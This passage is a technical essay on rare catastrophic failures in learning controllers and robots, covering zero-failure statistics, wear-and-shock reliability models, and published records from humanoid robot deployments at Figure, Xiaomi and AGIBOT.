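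Requiring both errors makes the definition too narrow for practical use. The controller in the inspection example uses the exact cost of a failure, so the failure is not a stationary black swan. The controller still skips every inspection, because it estimates the probability of failure as zero, and the cost then has no effect on the decision.

### Do people underweight rare losses?

The S-shaped w gives rare losses too little weight, which conflicts with one of Lee and colleagues' own examples. They describe an insurance policy that costs 15 and covers a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Going without it costs only 10 on average, yet most people would buy it. Under cumulative prospect theory, they do so because they give rare losses too much weight.

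How people respond to a rare risk depends on how they learn about it. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) discusses a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds accept the certain loss, while most who learn the odds by trying both options take the gamble.

Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, where students repeatedly chose between two doors on a screen and saw the result of each choice. One door always lost 4 points and the other had a 10% chance of losing 40, so the average loss was the same. In the second half of the experiment, students chose the risky door 79% of the time. A model in which people recall only three past outcomes fitted the choices well, and three random draws miss a 10% event 73% of the time (0.9³).

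The tendency was somewhat weaker when the rare outcome was also the most extreme one, probably because extreme outcomes are easier to remember. The experiment used small stakes and 10% events, so it is weak evidence of how large the error would be for a one-in-a-million failure. But a controller trained only on its own logs also learns from experience, and a small sample of those logs will usually lack the rare event too. The S-shaped w therefore seems reasonable for such a controller, even though it does not fit the insurance buyer.

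### What the five theorems establish

Theorems 1 and 2 describe cases in which distorted perception does no harm. If there is only one step and the action fully determines the reward, the best action is the same in the true and distorted tasks, because u never reverses the order of two rewards. The inspection decision does not meet the second condition, because whether skipping an inspection leads to a loss depends on chance.

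Theorem 2 extends the result to tasks with many steps but only two states. The proof assumes that rewards arrive only at the end, so the best action is the one most likely to lead to the better state, and w preserves the order of these probabilities. Without this assumption, the result fails. For example, if the two states are "working" and "broken" and an inspection before the end reduces the reward by 15, a controller that treats the 1% probability as zero still makes the wrong choice.

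Theorem 3 shows that in some tasks with three states and two steps, distorted probabilities lead to the wrong policy even if every reward is perceived correctly. This proves that harmful misperceptions can exist, but not that every controller has one. Jin and Lee's conclusion from a version of this theorem, that black swans are inevitable in complex systems, is therefore too strong.

Theorem 4 has two parts. As the agent collects more data, its estimated value for a policy approaches the value in the perceived process. The gap between the perceived and true values, however, has a lower bound proportional to

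((R_max − R_bs) · ε_min − R_bs · ε) · (R_max − R_bs) · C / R_max².

R_max is the largest possible loss, R_bs is the loss size beyond which u understates a loss by more than C, and ε_min is the smallest probability of any black swan. Lee and colleagues also assume that under a safe perception, meaning one with no black swans, every loss would seem at least as bad as it does to the agent.

The bound is informative only if it is positive, which requires (R_max − R_bs) · ε_min > R_bs · ε. Since ε_min cannot exceed ε, R_bs must be less than half of R_max. If the largest loss is 5,000 and the agent seriously understates only losses above 3,000, the theorem does not guarantee a gap. Even without the formula, the torque log shows that an agent cannot use data that leave out an event to correct a belief that the event never happens.

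Theorem 5 concerns how long an agent must run to have at least a probability δ of meeting a black swan. Lee and colleagues give

t ≥ ln(δ / p_min) / ln(1 − p_max) + 1,

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest possible chances per step. Their proof reverses an inequality. If both chances are 1% and δ is 95%, the formula gives t ≥ −452, which would mean that a 95% chance exists from the first step. The standard calculation starts from (1 − p)ᵗ, the probability of t independent steps without the event, and gives t ≥ ln(1 − δ) / ln(1 − p). That comes to 299 steps.

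The theorem also assumes that, under the best policy, any state can follow any other in a single step. This excludes lasting damage such as a seized joint, which prevents the robot from returning to its earlier states.

### Does a black swan need a changing world?

Researchers have mostly attributed black swans to changing environments, and some clearly do arise that way. Suppose a new supplier's castings have a sharp edge that can cut an air hose. A controller that put the chance of a cut hose at zero would have been correct before the switch, but wrong if it kept that estimate afterward.

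Lee and colleagues' best evidence that black swans can occur in an unchanging world is an accident on 4 May 1961. Victor Prather rose to 113,720 feet in a balloon to test a space suit. The test succeeded, but during the ocean landing he opened his faceplate for fresh air, slipped into the water and drowned as the suit filled. An open faceplate had always been dangerous in water, but the planners had underestimated the danger.

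Their main example, the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, is less convincing. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in its last 72 hours. But a bank needs lenders who trust it, so the change in perception also changed Lehman's conditions.

Some apparent black swans may be the end of a process that nobody was watching. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that large financial crashes come from identifiable feedbacks, such as herding and borrowing, and cites successful warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before corrections in Chinese markets. A few successes don't show how many warnings were false. Still, gearbox wear also causes further wear, and the resulting seizure looks sudden only if nobody has been measuring friction.

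In Proposition 1, Lee and colleagues show that any black swan counts as stationary over a short enough interval, because nothing can change within a single time step. Even the cut hose is a stationary black swan if one looks only at the moment when the hose is cut. This makes it harder to distinguish changing worlds from unchanging ones.

The distinction still matters in practice, but it depends on how fast the risk changes compared with how fast engineers can estimate it. An event with a 0.1% chance per shift needs about 3,000 shifts to have a 95% chance of occurring at least once, which takes 1,000 days at three shifts a day. If wear doubles the risk every year, an estimate from one machine will be out of date before it is complete, and engineers need a model of how the risk grows. If the risk is steady, they can collect more data, and a hundred similar arms would supply 3,000 shifts in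 ten days.

### What a clean record shows

A run of shifts without an event limits how high the risk is likely to be, but less tightly than people tend to assume. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons for n above 30.

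After 1,000 shifts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% per shift. For an arm that works three shifts a day, that still allows roughly three failures a year. The inspection breaks even at this same rate, so nearly a year without a failure is barely enough to justify skipping it.

The bound is much harder to lower for very rare events. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) mentions safety goals for autonomous vehicles that are a hundred or a thousand times stricter than the average for human drivers. If people have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, showing a rate a hundred times lower would take about 30 billion miles without a fatal crash. The study therefore combines road tests with earlier evidence, such as how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults.

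The 3/n rule also assumes that the failure probability p is the same in every run. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as a simplifying assumption, and wear breaks it. A thousand failure-free shifts on new gears are weak evidence about the next thousand on worn gears, and failure-free shifts with light parts don't show how the robot will handle heavy ones.

The record may also be wrong. If one failure went unlogged in those 1,000 shifts, the bound should be about 0.47%, not 0.3%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers a related problem, in which assessors know how many failures occurred but not their types. It recommends calculating the confidence for every possible split between types and using the lowest.

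The 95% upper bound is not a best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it to be cautious can backfire in a decision. After 500 quiet shifts the bound is 0.6%, which makes skipping appear to cost 30 per shift. If records from similar arms suggest a rate near 0.05%, skipping costs about 2.50, and each inspection wastes 12.50. It is better to use all the available information and to state how uncertain the result is.

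### Why experience comes too late for the first occurrence

An event that has not yet happened has a frequency of zero in a controller's own records. For example, a controller that scores each option by its average past cost will skip inspections if skipping has cost 0 so far and inspecting costs 15. If a failure in shift 100 then costs 5,000, the average cost of skipping jumps to 50 and the controller begins to inspect. This may be tolerable when the loss is only money, but if the failure destroys the arm or injures someone, the controller has started inspecting too late.

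If a controller that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule gives a kind of shock a starting probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because the rule multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence. A starting probability as small as one in a million avoids this problem.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines the case in which a mistake is irreparable. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees are guaranteed to have an average shortfall per step that approaches zero, which still permits any number of serious mistakes. Plaut and colleagues instead score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If that chance is 99.9% per step, the product over 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

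An agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot tell whether an untried one is harmless or disastrous. Plaut and colleagues therefore let it ask a mentor, such as a human operator. They assume that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar ones. They prove that even then, an agent in the worst case must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, their algorithm asks less and less often, and its total added risk over the mentor's approaches zero.

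*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward. The agent mostly follows a default algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they do not cover hazards the mentor has also overlooked. They also assume the mentor's policy is fixed, but a technician's advice about a new arm may be wrong for a worn one.

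Information about a first occurrence therefore has to come from outside the machine's own history. Hertwig and Wulff point out that descriptions can warn people of events that nobody has yet lived through. For a robot, this could be a failure report from another factory or a fault that an engineer adds to a simulator. Jin and Lee propose stress tests in simulation or at small scale, where a failure does no lasting harm. These tests can expose the controller to hazards that are known but neglected. However, a simulator can't reproduce the failure of a part it doesn't model, such as a burst air hose.

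## How wear and shocks make each other worse

A collision may chip a gear tooth in a robot arm without stopping the arm, and a chipped tooth wears faster than a whole one. Wear can also make the next collision more damaging, because a worn tooth has less metal to carry the load. Reliability engineers, who estimate how long machines will last, have modeled parts that face both wear and shocks.

*Reliability and maintenance modeling for systems subject to multiple dependent competing failure processes* (Peng, Feng and Coit, 2010) describes a part that can fail in two ways. A soft failure occurs when accumulated wear passes a set limit. A hard failure occurs when a single shock is stronger than the part can bear. The two processes compete because whichever failure comes first ends the part's life, and they are dependent because the same shocks contribute to both.

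### Building the model

The model starts with ordinary wear, X(t), which could be the metal lost or the free play gained by time t. Peng and colleagues assume it grows linearly. *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (Song, Yousefi and colleagues, 2019) uses a gamma process, in which the wear over a period of length t is drawn at random from a gamma distribution with mean αt/β and variance αt/β². The draw is always positive, so wear never reverses. If α is 4 per year and β is 10 per millimetre, a part loses 0.4 mm a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. After ten years the average loss is 4 mm and the standard deviation is about 0.6 mm.

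In a gamma process, the wear in one period does not depend on earlier wear. This is a weakness for gearboxes, where existing wear tends to cause more. Niu (2026), in *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects*, generalizes the process by replacing αt with any rising function of time, so average wear can at least accelerate. Niu also gives each unit its own random tendency to wear, since two parts of the same type may wear at different speeds.

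Shocks arrive at random times. In the simplest version of the model, they follow a Poisson process with an average rate of λ per year, so the chance of a shock in the next hour does not depend on how many have already struck. Each shock has a size W, such as a force in newtons, and adds damage Y to the wear. The part fails softly when the gradual wear X plus the total shock damage ΣY exceeds the limit H, and fails hard when any W exceeds the limit D.

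Other models include only some of these effects. Mercier and Pham (2014), in *A random shock model with mixed effect*, distinguish extreme models, in which a shock can cause immediate failure; cumulative models, in which shocks add damage; and mixed models, in which shocks can do either. Niu's cumulative model represents shock damage as a second gamma process on top of ordinary wear, because particles, vibration and pressure changes do lasting harm that builds up. This suits frequent small shocks, but the model has no term for a single shock that breaks the part.

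The limit D is a property of the part, but H is often a choice, since nothing breaks when the free play in a robot joint passes its limit. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025), a tutorial on degradation data, notes that applying different limits to the same wear curves can give very different failure times. A joint used to position a drill will therefore count as failed years before one that wears at the same rate but is used to stack boxes.

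### The chance of surviving until time t

Song and colleagues give a formula for reliability, R(t), the probability that a part is still working at time t. For a single part it is

R(t) = Σₘ P(W < D)ᵐ · P(X(t) + Y₁ + … + Yₘ < H) · e^(−λt) (λt)ᵐ / m!

where m takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. The last factor, e^(−λt) (λt)ᵐ / m!, is the probability of exactly m shocks by time t. P(W < D)ᵐ is the chance that none of those m shocks breaks the part. The middle factor is the chance that ordinary wear plus the damage from m shocks stays below the limit. Their product is the chance of surviving with exactly m shocks, and the sum covers every possible number of shocks.

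Suppose a part wears by exactly 0.4 mm a year and fails when its total wear reaches 5 mm. Shocks come once a year on average, and each adds 0.5 mm of wear but is too weak to break the part on its own. After four years, gradual wear has used up 1.6 mm, so a seventh shock would push the part past its limit. By the Poisson formula, 11% of such parts have had at least seven shocks by then and have failed. The same calculation shows that 17% last more than seven years. Because every part wears gradually at the same rate, their lifetimes differ only because the number and timing of shocks vary.

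Song and colleagues assume that every shock reaches every part, as when one collision jolts all six joints of an arm. For a machine that stops when any part fails, they therefore multiply the first two factors across all the parts before summing over m.

A University of Houston thesis, *Reliability and Maintenance Modeling of Complex Systems Under Multiple Dependent Competing Failure*, warns that engineers may miscalculate reliability if they treat the failure processes as independent. Their estimate can be too low or too high. If one shock in ten breaks the part in the example, the full formula gives it a 12% chance of lasting seven years. Multiplying the chance of avoiding soft failure (17%) by the chance of avoiding hard failure (50%) gives 9%. This is slightly too low because a part that happens to receive few shocks is likely to avoid both failures. Leaving shock damage out of the wear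 calculation is the dangerous mistake, because soft failure then seems impossible within seven years and the estimate rises to 50%.

### Two feedbacks

In the basic formula, a shock adds damage but does not affect how fast the part wears afterwards. Rafiee, Feng and Coit (2014), in *Reliability modeling for dependent competing failure processes with changing degradation rate*, let shocks speed up later wear and compare four possible triggers:

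- the first shock above a critical size
- two shocks in quick succession
- a certain number of large shocks, however far apart
- an unbroken run of large shocks

The choice of trigger determines what an operator needs to record. The size of the largest shock so far is enough to detect a single critical shock, and a running count of large shocks is enough to detect when they reach a set number. Detecting two shocks in quick succession requires the time of each shock, and detecting an unbroken run of large shocks requires the size of each shock, in order.

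*Reliability Analysis of Systems Subject to Mutually Dependent Competing Failure Processes* (Yousefi and Coit, 2019) uses the first trigger. A shock above a damage threshold D₀ raises the gamma process's α from then on, and a shock above a higher threshold D₁ makes the part fail immediately.

Wear can also make shocks more frequent. Fan, Zeng and colleagues, in *Modeling dependent competing failure processes with degradation-shock dependence*, represent this with a shock rate that rises in proportion to wear:

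λ(t) = λ₀ + γX(t).

Here λ₀ is the rate for a new part, and γ measures how strongly wear affects it. *Reliability modeling for dependent competing failure processes with mutually dependent degradation process* (Che, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) also makes each shock increase the chance of the next. In the version that Yousefi and Coit adopt, i earlier shocks multiply the rate by 1 + ηi, so with η = 0.2 the rate doubles after five shocks. The Poisson factor in the reliability formula no longer holds, because the chance of another shock now depends on the part's history.

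The average part in the earlier example shows the size of these effects. Wear alone takes 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 years to reach the limit. One shock a year raises the total loss to 0.9 mm a year and cuts the life to about 5.6 years. At that rate, the part has lost 1.8 mm by year 2. If a severe shock then doubles the rate of ordinary wear, the part loses 1.3 mm a year from then on and lasts about 4.5 years in total.

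Wear can also make shocks more frequent. Suppose each millimetre of total wear adds 0.4 shocks a year, so that the rate rises from one a year on a new part to three a year at the 5 mm limit. Average wear x then follows dx/dt = 0.9 + 0.2x and reaches the limit in about 3.7 years.

| What the calculation includes | Years to reach 5 mm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary wear only | 12.5 |
| Wear and one shock a year | 5.6 |
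| The same, with a severe shock at year 2 that doubles the wear rate | 4.5 |
| Wear and shocks that become more frequent with wear | 3.7 |
| Both feedbacks | 3.4 |

In this example, simply adding shock damage to wear cuts the part's life to 5.6 years. The feedbacks then remove about two-fifths of that, which is far fewer years than the added shock damage removes.

Some models add a third link, in which the part becomes easier to break. In *Reliability assessment of interactive competing failure processes under the generalized Pólya shock* (Bian and Wang, 2026), the hard-failure limit falls as wear accumulates, and the part needs more time to recover between shocks. *Reliability analysis for dependent competing failure processes with changing degradation rate* (Hao and Yang, 2018) models the concrete piers of sea bridges, which corrode and are sometimes hit by ships. A harmful collision changes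 both the rate at which the pier deteriorates and the force it can withstand.

### Sliding spools and servo valves

Fan and colleagues apply their model to a sliding spool, a rod that moves inside a sleeve to control the flow of oil in a hydraulic system. Rubbing between the spool and sleeve produces debris, which contaminates the oil and can jam the spool. A particle about as wide as the gap between them jams the spool at once, and smaller ones collect in the gap until they jam it. Larger particles do little harm because they cannot enter the gap.

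Fan and colleagues built an artificial case around a physical mechanism from earlier experiments. Domain experts estimated the parameters, which Fan and colleagues treat as exact. The spool wears by an average of 0.0001 mm per second, reaching its 5 mm limit in about 14 hours. The initial shock rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per second, and particle diameters are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.2 mm and a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. Particles 1.5 to 1.6 mm in diameter cause an immediate jam. These values illustrate the method but are a poor guide to how long a real valve lasts.

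They do show how much depends on γ. An average of 1.25 particles arrive before the spool wears out when γ is zero, and about 14 when γ is 10⁻⁴. Roughly 4% of particles are the right size to jam the spool immediately, so the chance of such a jam before wear-out rises from about 5% to 45%, not counting jams caused by the build-up of smaller particles. Fan and colleagues suggest filtering the oil, since removing debris weakens the link between wear and jamming.

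In simulations of further links, reliability fell significantly when accumulated shock damage sped up wear, because the extra wear brought more shocks. Another plausible feedback, in which the debris grew larger as the spool wore, made almost no difference because the particles soon became too large to enter the gap.

Yousefi and Coit's example is a jet pipe servo valve, another hydraulic valve that can wear or jam. They took some of their values from Fan and colleagues and from Che and colleagues, and assumed the rest.

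| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Wear limit, H | 5 mm | Borrowed |
| Shock size that causes hard failure, D₁ | 40 N | Borrowed |
| Damage per shock, Y | Mean 0.5 mm, deviation 0.1 mm | Borrowed |
| Initial shock rate, λ₀ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Borrowed |
| Effect of wear on the shock rate, γ | 0.001 | Borrowed |
| Effect of each shock on the next, η | 0.2 | Borrowed |
| Shock size that speeds up wear, D₀ | 30 N | Assumed |
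| Shock size, W | Normal, mean 10 N, deviation 5 N | Assumed |
| Gamma parameter α, before and after a severe shock | 0.5 and 0.9 | Assumed |
| Gamma parameter β | 1.2 | Assumed |

In 100,000 simulated histories, reliability was lower when severe shocks could speed up wear. This result is hard to reconcile with the listed values. A severe shock must exceed 30 N, which is four standard deviations above the mean, so only about one shock in 32,000 is severe. Ten average shocks add 5 mm of wear, which is the whole wear limit. A valve therefore has at most about a 0.03% chance of receiving a severe shock during its life, so the speed-up should barely affect the reliability curve.

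Measurements from real parts are scarcer, and they do not always show that interactions worsen damage. In *A compositional method to model dependent failure behavior based on PoF models*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested a spool that underwent both adhesive wear from direct rubbing and abrasive wear from hard particles. A model that let the two kinds of wear interact fitted the data better than a straight line, with a mean squared error of 0.53 against 5.80. But the interaction slowed the wear, because the test covered the running-in period, when new surfaces were still smoothing each other. The test involved no shocks, so it did not directly test either feedback between wear and shocks.

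For robots, the closest evidence comes from strain-wave gears, also called harmonic drives. *Reliability analysis for dependent competing failure of harmonic drive* (2021) combines life tests and stiffness measurements to study gears that can either break or gradually lose stiffness. *Reliability evaluation for precision degradation failure and dependent competing failure* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds loss of precision and checks its model against gears that failed in life tests. *Reliability modeling of systems under dependent competing failures using bilateral coupling variables* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies a model in which wear and shocks affect each other to a humanoid robot, but only in a numerical example.

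### How likely is a fatal shock?

The servo-valve example depends heavily on the assumed distribution of shock sizes. If they are normally distributed with a mean of 10 N and a standard deviation of 5 N, the 40 N limit is six standard deviations above the mean. Only about one shock in a billion would exceed it, so hard failure has almost no effect on the calculation.

A Pareto distribution gives a very different result because it has a heavy tail, meaning the probability of large values falls slowly. With a shape of 3, the chance of a shock larger than w is (w₀ / w)³, where w₀ is the smallest possible shock. For a mean of 10 N, w₀ must be 6.67 N, so the chance of exceeding 40 N is (6.67 / 40)³, or about one in 200. The standard deviation is 5.8 N, close to the 5 N of the normal distribution. In a fleet of 1,000 valves that each receive one shock a year, the expected number of fatal shocks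 in five years is about 23 under the Pareto distribution and 0.000005 under the normal distribution.

Song and colleagues also use normally distributed shock sizes and say that this does not restrict their model. Their formula does accept any distribution, but the choice of distribution can change the result by a factor of several million. *Reliability modeling for dependent competing failure processes with phase-type distribution* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calculates the share of fatal shocks from the same normal curve.

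Bian and Wang defend the normal distribution as a convenient approximation for shock sizes, provided that the mean is far more than three times the standard deviation, so that negative sizes almost never occur. Their gear example breaks this condition, with a mean shock size of 150 and a standard deviation of 200, which would make nearly a quarter of all shocks negative. Since damage in their model is proportional to shock size plus a small constant, most of the negative shocks would reduce the gear's accumulated damage.

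A few dozen measured shocks could probably distinguish purely normal shocks from purely Pareto ones, because the Pareto distribution has no shocks below 6.67 N. They would be much less useful for detecting rare shocks with a separate cause. Suppose 199 shocks in 200 follow the normal distribution and the other is a 50 N blow from a dropped load. A log of 100 shocks has a 61% chance of containing no such blow, and the normal distribution would then fit it well. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one shock in 200 is fatal requires about 600 shocks without a fatal one. Showing that fewer than one in a billion is fatal would require about three billion.

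The tail also affects how much wear matters. Suppose that wear lowers the hard-failure limit from 40 to 30 N. Under the normal distribution, the fatal share rises from one in a billion to one in 32,000, so shocks almost never break a new part and wear creates nearly all the danger. Under the Pareto distribution, the share rises from one in 216 to one in 91. New parts then break too, so replacing worn ones gives much less protection.

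### Treating drift and shocks as separate problems

Suppose one engineer studies only wear in the example part and another studies only shocks. The first finds that wear takes 12.5 years to reach the limit. The second finds that shocks of 0.5 mm, at one a year, take ten years. If they plan for the shorter of the two lives, they expect ten years from a part that lasts about 5.6 on average. They overestimate its life because each has allowed the full 5 mm for a single cause, even though both calculations are otherwise correct.

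A severe shock is another reason to distrust a straight-line forecast of remaining life. At year 2, such a forecast predicts that the example part will fail at 5.6 years, but if the latest shock has doubled the rate of ordinary wear, the part will fail at about 4.5 years.

These feedbacks also complicate making a task stationary by adding hidden variables to its state. The wear level alone is not enough, because two joints with 2 mm of wear can have different futures if one of them has taken a severe shock. The state must also include the current wear rate and, in Che and colleagues' model, the number of past shocks. If a controller received only an estimate of current wear, the task would still appear non-stationary.

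It can be reasonable to treat wear and shocks separately when the link between them is weak. In Fan and colleagues' simulations with a small γ, jams caused most failures early in the spool's life and wear caused most later, so engineers could study the two periods separately. To check whether the link is weak in a particular type of robot arm, an operator could use its records to compare how often new and worn arms suffer shocks, as long as the worn arms have not also been doing harder jobs.

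## What long-running deployments have recorded

Comparing how shocks affect new and worn machines requires years of records from many machines, and the companies that hold such records seldom publish them. Most public evidence comes from a few long deployments and a larger number of short trials. A report is most useful when it gives the running time, what changed, how someone noticed the change and how the operators responded.

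### Eleven months at a BMW plant

The American company Figure put its second-generation humanoid robot, Figure 02, to work in BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots took part over 11 months. They ran for more than 1,250 hours in ten-hour weekday shifts and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

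Figure set three targets: a full cycle in 84 seconds, all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. Assembly Magazine points out that Figure published no results for any of them. The totals don't show whether the robots met the targets either. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, so 1,250 hours works out to an average of 150 seconds per cycle. The robots may have met the 84-second target and spent the rest of the time waiting for the line, or they may have been slower than the target.

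Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a count, and says the forearm failed most often. The forearm packed three axes of movement into a small, hot space with a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For its next robot, Figure 03, the company removed both the board and the cables that moved with the wrist. This suggests that the electronics or repeatedly bent cables caused the failures, rather than worn gears. But in this account, Figure does not say how the forearms failed or after how many hours. Failure times would help separate the causes, since wear makes failures more frequent with age, manufacturing faults tend to show up early, and outside shocks can come at any age.

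The job was also a poor test for joint wear, because the robot only had to place each part within 5 mm. At 1 m from a joint, a 5 mm error corresponds to an angular error of 0.29°, nearly six times the 0.05° of free play in the earlier gearbox example. Figure also built tools for calibrating the robots on site. The sizes of the corrections would have made a good record of drift, but Figure's account doesn't give any.

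Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that Figure has since melted down most of its Figure 02 robots at a foundry in Finland, because their custom parts made them slow to dismantle. If engineers did not measure the joints first, the evidence of how those joints wore is lost.

### As many steps on a treadmill

On 19 October 2026 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days in a row. It had taken 1.2 million steps, the same number Figure estimates for the whole BMW deployment.

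| | Figure 02 at BMW | Figure 03 on the treadmill |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1.2 million (estimate) | 1.2 million |
| Distance | 200 miles | 348 miles |
| Average step | 27 cm | 47 cm |
| Running time | 1,250 hours over 11 months | 216 hours over nine days |
| Steps per hour | About 960 | About 5,600 |
| Load carried | Sheet-metal parts | None |

If the two robots at BMW shared the steps equally, the Figure 03 took twice as many as either of them. Its step count is useful evidence about metal fatigue in the legs, which depends on how many times a part is loaded and how heavily. However, walking on a treadmill repeats one stride, without the stops and turns that were probably common in the short steps at BMW. Walking also puts little strain on the forearm, the weakest part at BMW, and grease and seals hardly age in nine days.

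Adcock described the test as a side project meant to push the robot until something failed. According to *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* (Schock, 2026), the robot was still walking when Adcock posted the result, so the test gives a minimum life for this one motion, not a failure time. Even that minimum is uncertain, because the robot drew power through a cable and Adcock published no maintenance log showing whether anyone replaced parts. Figure also has not said whether one robot walked for all nine days, according to Le Fil Robotique.

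An earlier demonstration makes that last doubt reasonable. In May 2026 Figure broadcast about 200 hours of parcel sorting, during which its robots handled 249,560 parcels. Several robots kept the sorting station running for nine days by taking turns of three to four hours each. No single robot ran for the whole period, and the hours any one robot worked can't be calculated from the number of parcels.

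### Xiaomi's eight-hour shift

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, has published results from its own car factory in stages. In March 2026, humanoid robots fitted self-tapping nuts there in a three-hour trial, which TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) describes as a supervised "internship". eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* reports a cycle time of 76 seconds and a success rate of 90.2%. If each cycle was one attempt, a robot failed about 14 of about 142 attempts.

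By July the success rate for nuts had reached 98%, according to Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026), and the robot could also sort flexible parts with 90% success. In November, Xiaomi announced that the robot had sorted side covers for car consoles for an eight-hour shift. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) relays the company's statement that the robot met the day's production requirements and corrected its own errors.

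Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, notes that Xiaomi gave neither the number of parts sorted nor the success rate. The omission matters because in July the robots had sorted console panels, which are flexible, with 90% success. If attempts are independent, a robot that fails one attempt in ten but always gets a second try will succeed 99% of the time. Xiaomi could truthfully report either figure for the same machine, and a factory would need both because every retry takes time.

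The robots recharged after about three hours and again after six, according to a blog post that Maxam also cites. If so, they never worked much longer on one charge than the three hours of the March trial.

These results cannot show whether the robots are wearing out. A faultless eight-hour shift by one robot is still compatible, by the 3/n rule, with a failure every 2.7 hours on average, and gears do not wear noticeably in a day. The rise from 90.2% to 98% came while engineers were still improving the robot, so even if some parts had begun to wear, better software could have hidden the effect. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026), Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said in March that the mean time between failures was improving, but without the hours and failure counts, outsiders cannot tell how long it was to begin with.

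### A day in a convenience store

AGIBOT, a robot maker in Shanghai, chose a less orderly workplace. On 2 and 3 November 2026, six of its Genie G2 robots worked for 24 hours in a convenience store that stayed open to customers. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) gives the company's total of 1,730 completed tasks:

- 683 customers greeted
- 369 orders fetched and delivered
- 277 shelf checks and restockings
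- 147 cups of coffee
- 128 tables cleared
- 126 hot meals

Greetings therefore make up 39% of the total, although a greeting is much easier to complete than a meal. The list also leaves out failed attempts, such as the corn cobs the hot-food robot occasionally dropped.

Conditions changed in a recurring daily pattern, from the lunch rush to the quiet of the night. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) mentions that visitors also put obstacles in the robots' way and shook a container while a robot was trying to pick up food from it.

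The worst failure began with something more ordinary, a full rubbish bin. The cleaning robot came to it on night duty, left its planned route and ended up outside the store. Full bins are common in shops, but the controller evidently had no suitable response to one. AGIBOT judged that this robot had failed, as had the shelf-patrol robot, which seldom started work on its own and fell behind the pace of the store. A count of completed tasks cannot reveal this second kind of failure, because a task that a robot never starts is not recorded.

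AGIBOT told Gasgoo that it had tracked how often humans took over, how long recovery took and how much of the time the system was available. Those figures would indicate reliability better than the task count does. TechSpot points out that the report of 24 hours' continuous work does not specify whether individual robots needed charging, maintenance or human help. In *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, the consultant Neely (2026) advises buyers to ask for a log of exceptions that shows how often the robot stops, what it does then, and who notices.

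### Sixty problems on a tablet line

An earlier AGIBOT deployment comes closer to supplying such a log. Its robots began work on a secondary production line at a tablet factory in Nanchang in December 2025 and moved to the main line in March. They took tablets from a conveyor and put them into test equipment. In June 2026 the company broadcast six days of this work. *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) covered the broadcast for the news service Yicai.

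Early in the broadcast, a robot lost communication with the test equipment. Two tablets ended up stacked, and a person had to intervene. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. The success rate dipped to 99.96% and finished at 99.99%.

AGIBOT (2026) gives the same final rate in its announcement but does not mention the fault. It reports 64,828 tasks and a line output of 17,625 tablets. About six tasks failed if the rate refers to tasks, or about two tablets if it refers to tablets, which could be the two that got stacked. The running time is also unclear, since AGIBOT gives more than 64 hours in this announcement and about 100 cumulative hours in another. The larger figure may be the combined hours of several robots.

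Zhang also reports that engineers had found and fixed about 60 problems since the robots arrived, including sensor misreadings that made robots collide and mismatched protocols that lost commands. These are faults of a new installation. Reliability engineers often draw a machine's failure rate over its life as a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate is high at first, while people find design and assembly faults, then low for years, then high again as parts wear out. The first six months on the tablet line probably belong to the early period. They show that a team can remove early faults quickly, but not when wear will start to raise the failure rate.

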